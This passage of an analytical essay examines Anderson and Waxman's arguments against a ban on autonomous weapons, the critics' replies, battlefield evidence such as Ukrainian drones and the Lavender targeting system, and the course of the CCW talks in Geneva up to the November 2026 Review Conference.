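Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) answers twelve claims by unnamed "critics" and cites Anderson and Waxman in its footnotes to five of them, including the claims that a ban is premature and that it would sacrifice humanitarian benefits. The organization's 2016 report extends the list to sixteen and cites Anderson and Waxman's article with Reisner for the examples of deserts and missile defence. Other writers made the bolder technical claims. Michael Schmitt wrote that engineers could in theory program a weapon to assess military advantage, and Arkin was "convinced" that robots could behave more ethically than soldiers.

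Anderson and Waxman admit that autonomous weapons may never meet the required standard. But they reply to critics who say the weapons never will that this is also a forecast, and that nobody has a sound basis for it when research into machine decision-making is only a few decades old. In *Armed Robots*, an article for The New Republic, they concede that no one knows how far automation will reduce the harm of war, but say it would be morally wrong not to seek the gains.

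They were less careful in their first essay, which refers to "the humanitarian advantages created by the precision of some systems", in a passage that Asaro quotes. In the Hoover paper a year later, these became advantages that "may be created". Yet their conclusion grew stronger, from calling a ban treaty "ethically questionable" in 2012 to calling such proposals "normatively dubious, indeed wrong" in 2013. One would expect the case against a ban to weaken if the benefits are less certain.

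They are also much more confident in their prediction that armies will use these weapons than in their claims about how well the weapons will perform, so the charge of overconfidence fits the prediction better. Asaro objects that they offer no evidence that autonomous weapons are inevitable, and points out that many inventions fail or never catch on. He adds that if each small step towards autonomy looks acceptable, this may be a reason to look for a stopping point rather than to accept the result.

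Human Rights Watch concedes that there is "an equal lack of proof" on both sides about whether technology will solve the problem, so it appeals to the precautionary principle, a rule from environmental law under which states should not wait for scientific certainty before acting to prevent serious or irreversible damage. But if autonomous weapons would save 40 lives in every 1,000 attacks, a ban would also do serious damage. Human Rights Watch therefore also has to argue that a mistaken ban is easier to undo than a mistaken decision to build the weapons. This is plausible, since armies rarely give up a weapon that their rivals have. However, a ban on development would also prevent people from finding out that the ban was a mistake.

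In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and is untouched by fear or anger. Psychological research suggests that no such soldier exists, so critics may be underestimating human error. Marta Bo's 2025 article on the "humans vs. AWS" narrative rejects comparing people and machines in this way. People choose the training data, set the thresholds and decide where to send the weapon, so human error can remain in a system that feels no fear. Even if Heller is right about soldiers, machines may not do better.

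### What weapons in use can show

Wars since 2022 have produced much more evidence about AI that assists people than about fully autonomous weapons. In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian attack drones from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. This supports Anderson and Waxman's expectation that automation can make weapons more accurate. But typically a person picks the target and the software guides the drone over the last stretch, where jamming would otherwise cut the link. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's definition. The figures also count successful attacks on chosen targets, so they would include a strike on a civilian car that the operator had wrongly chosen.

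In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, and that they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined each target independently.

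Lavender did not fire anything, so it was not an autonomous weapon either. If the officers' account is accurate, a person approved every strike, but the process closely resembled Asaro's man at the screen. A rule that required only human approval would have allowed it. The 10 per cent figure is alarming, but judging whether machines do worse than people would also require an error rate for analysts who chose similar targets on their own.

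## Influence on the United States and its allies in the Geneva talks

Anderson and Waxman's fourth premise is that a treaty banning autonomous weapons would fail, and that states should develop norms gradually instead. American diplomats have defended a similar view in Geneva since formal talks began in 2017, and several allies have joined them. The similarity alone does not show that Anderson and Waxman persuaded the diplomats, who could have reached the view independently.

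### The case against a treaty

Anderson and Waxman doubt that a treaty could say clearly what it prohibits. Because autonomy increases in small steps, drafters would have to choose a maximum level of autonomy or a minimum level of human control. Anderson and colleagues find that even simple wordings leave questions open. A ban on "lethal decision making" by machines, for instance, does not settle whether a machine may attack a tank, which is a military object with people inside it. The same weapon may also have real supervision in one unit and almost none in another, depending on staffing, training and battlefield conditions, and an observer could not tell the difference from the hardware alone.

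The Pentagon's own directive nevertheless draws such a line, separating autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that a human operator has selected. If officials can apply this distinction to their own weapons, it can hardly be meaningless in a treaty. The difficulty lies more in verifying compliance than in defining the terms, because Pentagon officials can read the software and training manuals, whereas a treaty partner would have to trust a rival's description of them.

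The 1995 ban on blinding lasers shows one way to define a prohibited weapon that resembles permitted ones. Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and some of these can also damage eyes. The drafters prohibited only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. A treaty could similarly prohibit autonomous weapons designed to attack people and still allow missile defences. Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice". Including "in practice" would close a loophole but bring back the problem of knowing how an army uses its weapons.

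Anderson and Waxman next argue that a ban would favor states that refused to join or cheated. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines offers some support for this. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave. However, the treaty's members have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, so a ban can achieve a good deal without the great powers.

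A government that would cheat on a treaty is also unlikely to respect an informal standard. Under gradual norms, law-abiding states can at least keep autonomous weapons while they wait for others to behave better. This keeps their armies from falling behind, but it does not protect civilians from less scrupulous armies.

The remaining argument, that a ban would forgo humanitarian gains, also applies to temporary bans. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states to suspend the testing, production and use of lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on a legal framework. Anderson and colleagues replied that the laws of war already provide one.

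### The three-tiered alternative

The 2014 article proposes a three-level process instead of a ban. At the top level, an international instrument would at a minimum confirm that existing law governs autonomous weapons, that they are not inherently illegal, and that states must review them. It could also require every system to have a human override, a mechanism to neutralise itself, or sensors of a minimum quality. At the national level, each country would write its own rules and publish at least its general policies. At the lowest level, arms manufacturers and armed forces would turn the rules into design requirements, tests and operating procedures. They would also advise the people writing the rules, since often only manufacturers and soldiers understand the practical problems.

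Anderson and colleagues want work on all three levels to proceed in parallel, but the international instrument would come last. They do not insist on a treaty and are attracted to something like the Tallinn Manual, in which legal experts convened by a NATO-accredited centre set out how international law applies to cyber warfare. They would, however, involve governments more directly.

Anderson and Waxman accept in the Oxford chapter that a new CCW protocol may eventually be necessary, but they would not start with one. They argue that officials who are not negotiating can try out a legal interpretation without committing their governments to it, and that negotiators with no weapon in front of them will write generalities. The laws of war already contain plenty of those, but in their view states lack agreement on technical matters such as testing. Because the United States and its NATO and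 Asian allies are closest to the technology, Anderson and Waxman want them to begin this work.

### What may happen while states wait

One objection to Anderson and Waxman's approach is that armies will not wait for rules to develop. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, Pope Leo XIV and many humanitarian groups want states to act before autonomous weapons become too common to regulate easily. Activists told the agency that drones able to choose and strike targets independently had already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale. These campaigners were not responding to Anderson and Waxman, but their concern applies to the approach. If an instrument has to codify what states already do, early users of the weapons will shape its contents before anyone else has a say.

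The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss made a more general version of this argument in 2018. They think armies create standards of acceptable conduct just by developing and using weapons, whatever diplomats say. Decades of automated air defence, for instance, have accustomed armies to operators who have only seconds to intervene. A later treaty might describe this limited role as normal.

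In 2014, Anderson and colleagues saw a "probably short-lived" opportunity to develop rules before armies fielded the weapons in large numbers. But they also want the instrument to codify practices on which states have already converged. Both ideas are plausible, but together they leave a very short period in which to write the instrument, after states have enough of the weapons to have learned from them but before armies have so many that they refuse to give any up.

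Critics can also object that this method lets the leading military powers write the rules for everyone else. Anderson and Waxman openly describe their approach as slow and "unapologetically state-centric", in contrast to one that centres on international institutions or campaign groups. They used the phrase to describe their method, not to answer a particular critic, and it does not explain why a country without such weapons should accept rules made by countries that have them. They do add the condition that the United States and its allies must share more information than they might like. If these states keep their test results secret, other governments will have little reason to trust their norms.

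### American and allied papers

Between 2017 and 2019, the United States submitted several working papers to the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that holds the formal talks. In 2017 it presented the existing laws of war, together with weapons reviews and the Pentagon's directive, as the framework for dealing with autonomy. In 2019 it stressed that the law imposes duties on people and states, not machines, so a weapon need not make legal judgments if a person can use it lawfully. Anderson and Waxman make nearly the same point when they expect commanders to do much of the legal analysis.

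In 2019 the expert group also adopted eleven guiding principles by consensus, and the CCW's member states endorsed them that November. The principles confirm that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that states must determine whether a new weapon is lawful. This is close to the minimum content of Anderson and colleagues' instrument. But governments that wanted a ban also accepted the principles, because agreeing that existing law applies does not commit them to Anderson and Waxman's claim that it is sufficient. The principles do not settle whether it is.

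A 2018 American working paper on humanitarian benefits comes closest to their second premise. It lists ways autonomy could protect civilians, including munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, better information about where civilians are, better estimates of a strike's effects, and more accurate strikes. The United States concluded that states should encourage such innovation and not stigmatise or ban it. Most of these examples are more modest than a robot that behaves better than a soldier. Some also have an older source, since a 1996 CCW protocol already required certain mines to destroy or deactivate themselves.

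In 2023 Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Britain and the United States proposed draft articles on autonomous weapons. The articles would prohibit systems that are indiscriminate by nature, that cause unnecessary suffering, or that nobody could otherwise use lawfully. They would also have states reduce risks, for example by limiting a weapon's targets and the area and duration of its operation. The prohibitions largely repeat existing law, as Anderson and colleagues recommended. The sponsors also resemble the group of NATO and Asian allies that Anderson and Waxman wanted to take the lead, although France and Germany are not among them.

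Outside the CCW, the United States came closest to the sequence that Anderson and Waxman recommended in 2012, which was to set principles at home and then seek support abroad. It issued a directive in 2012 and launched a non-binding political declaration on the military use of AI in February 2023. More than 50 states had endorsed a revised version by the end of 2024. The declaration calls for legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, training, testing, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. However, the United States had already used this kind of diplomacy for other weapons, as in 2016, when it gathered more than 40 states behind a declaration on exporting armed drones.

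These documents lack the detailed technical norms that were supposed to justify the slow approach. The declaration calls for rigorous testing but sets no error rate, test method or minimum sensor quality. Eleven years after Anderson and Waxman's first essay, the gradual process had produced mostly generalities, the same result they had warned a hurried treaty would bring.

### The dispute over "human control"

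American officials have preferred the term human "judgment". In a second working paper from 2018, the United States argued that a commander can exercise judgment over the use of force without directly controlling the weapon, and that no single level of human involvement suits every situation. It added that greater autonomy can even help carry out a commander's intention, since a homing missile is more likely than an unguided one to hit the chosen target.

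Britain was more willing to use the disputed words, and in 2018 it submitted a paper on "human control", by which it meant control exercised at many points from a weapon's design to its use. France and Germany went further. In 2017 they proposed a political declaration affirming that people should keep sufficient control over lethal weapons, and in 2022 they joined five other European states in proposing to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command.

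The 2019 guiding principles avoid the phrase "meaningful human control" in favour of "human-machine interaction" and a responsible chain of "human command and control", terms broad enough for every delegation to accept. By 2025 the expert group was discussing a draft that combined the rival terms in "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Anderson and Waxman had predicted this kind of ambiguity, although the American preference for "appropriate" contributed to it.

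The United States objects to the word "control" for some weapons but not all. The first version of its 2023 declaration said that states should maintain human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons, which shows that US officials could write a firm rule about people when they wanted one. The final version omitted this sentence.

The Pentagon's directive requires human judgment, and under the guiding principles people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Neither adopts human–machine neutrality, which is Anderson and Waxman's most distinctive principle.

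### How strong the evidence of influence is

Anderson and Waxman's position resembles that of the American papers, but this is weak evidence of influence. Russia has also opposed binding rules, and Anderson and Waxman are unlikely to have persuaded it. States that are developing autonomous weapons have an obvious reason to prefer existing law to a ban. Anderson and Waxman attribute self-interest to the other side as well, suggesting that some countries wanted talks in order to slow down the United States.

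The similarities alone do not establish that American officials used the articles, so the question remains open. A citation in an official paper would be better evidence, though lawyers often cite articles that support views they already hold. A negotiator's statement that the articles had changed the American position, or an unusual phrase from them in an American draft, would be stronger evidence.

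In their Oxford chapter, Anderson and Waxman describe the CCW's 2014 and 2015 expert meetings in Geneva without mentioning any role of their own. Participation would at least show that they had access to the diplomats. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, who wrote the 2014 article together, all had professional ties to people who make military policy, and military lawyers read the journal that published it. But Waxman had left government by 2008, four years before the directive, and Reisner had worked for Israel.

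Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz had much firmer ties to American policy on autonomous weapons than Anderson and Waxman did, because they worked on it at the Pentagon. Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive. Horowitz, who wrote a primer on meaningful human control with Scharre in 2015, ran the office that oversaw the 2023 revision.

Some of the influence clearly ran from the Pentagon to Anderson and Waxman. They took their definition of an autonomous weapon from the 2012 directive, and in 2014 they praised the directive as a step towards the national rules they wanted. In the Oxford chapter they say that its substance drew on "long-standing" Defense Department understandings of policy and law. They also say that military lawyers, particularly in the Pentagon, ask what is wrong with the existing system of weapons reviews. Anderson and Waxman probably gave a public and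 more philosophical form to opinions that many government lawyers already held.

Anderson and Waxman could also have influenced the directive, since their first essay, which asked the United States to announce its principles publicly, is dated seven months earlier. But a directive of this kind has to pass through many offices, and officials had probably begun work on it before the essay appeared. The essay may still have helped officials defend the directive afterwards, though this kind of influence leaves little evidence.

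### The Review Conference of November 2026

In 2023 the CCW's members asked the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In September 2025, 42 states called the resulting draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, a research project linked to the Stop Killer Robots campaign. In September 2026, Le Poidevin reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that opposition from the United States and Russia made agreement on international rules doubtful.

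America's allies were divided before the Review Conference opened on 16 November. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, had asked for a strict mandate to negotiate, with a draft protocol due in 2027. Britain did not join them. The United States largely favoured letting each state impose its own controls in line with the laws of war, which corresponds to the national level of Anderson and colleagues' process. Anderson and Waxman had expected America's allies to converge with the United States, but by 2026 several of the most important ones wanted to negotiate a protocol.

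Elmer Schialer of Peru, the chair of the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). Around 100 countries at the conference supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Reuters, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*, The News International, 2026). The CCW decides by consensus, so the majority could not adopt binding rules over these objections.

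Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter for the advocacy group Lex International, followed the drafting. His *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes a draft under which the new protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". That draft is very close to the instrument that Anderson and colleagues proposed in 2014, but Løvold does not say which delegation wrote it. On Friday night the states that wanted a treaty gave up the commitment to a binding protocol. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by 3.30 on Saturday morning the text contained neither.

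The 128 member states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry called this a mandate to begin drafting, in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the talks should establish which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which states can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

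Anderson and Waxman predicted in the Oxford chapter that states would fail if they pushed for a formal treaty too quickly. The 2026 result fits that prediction, but it does not show that their reasons were right. The talks stalled because a few military powers did not want binding rules and the CCW gives every member a veto, not because nobody could define an autonomous weapon. Even if critics had won over Washington, Russia could have blocked the mandate. Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW, as supporters of the landmine treaty did in the 1990s.
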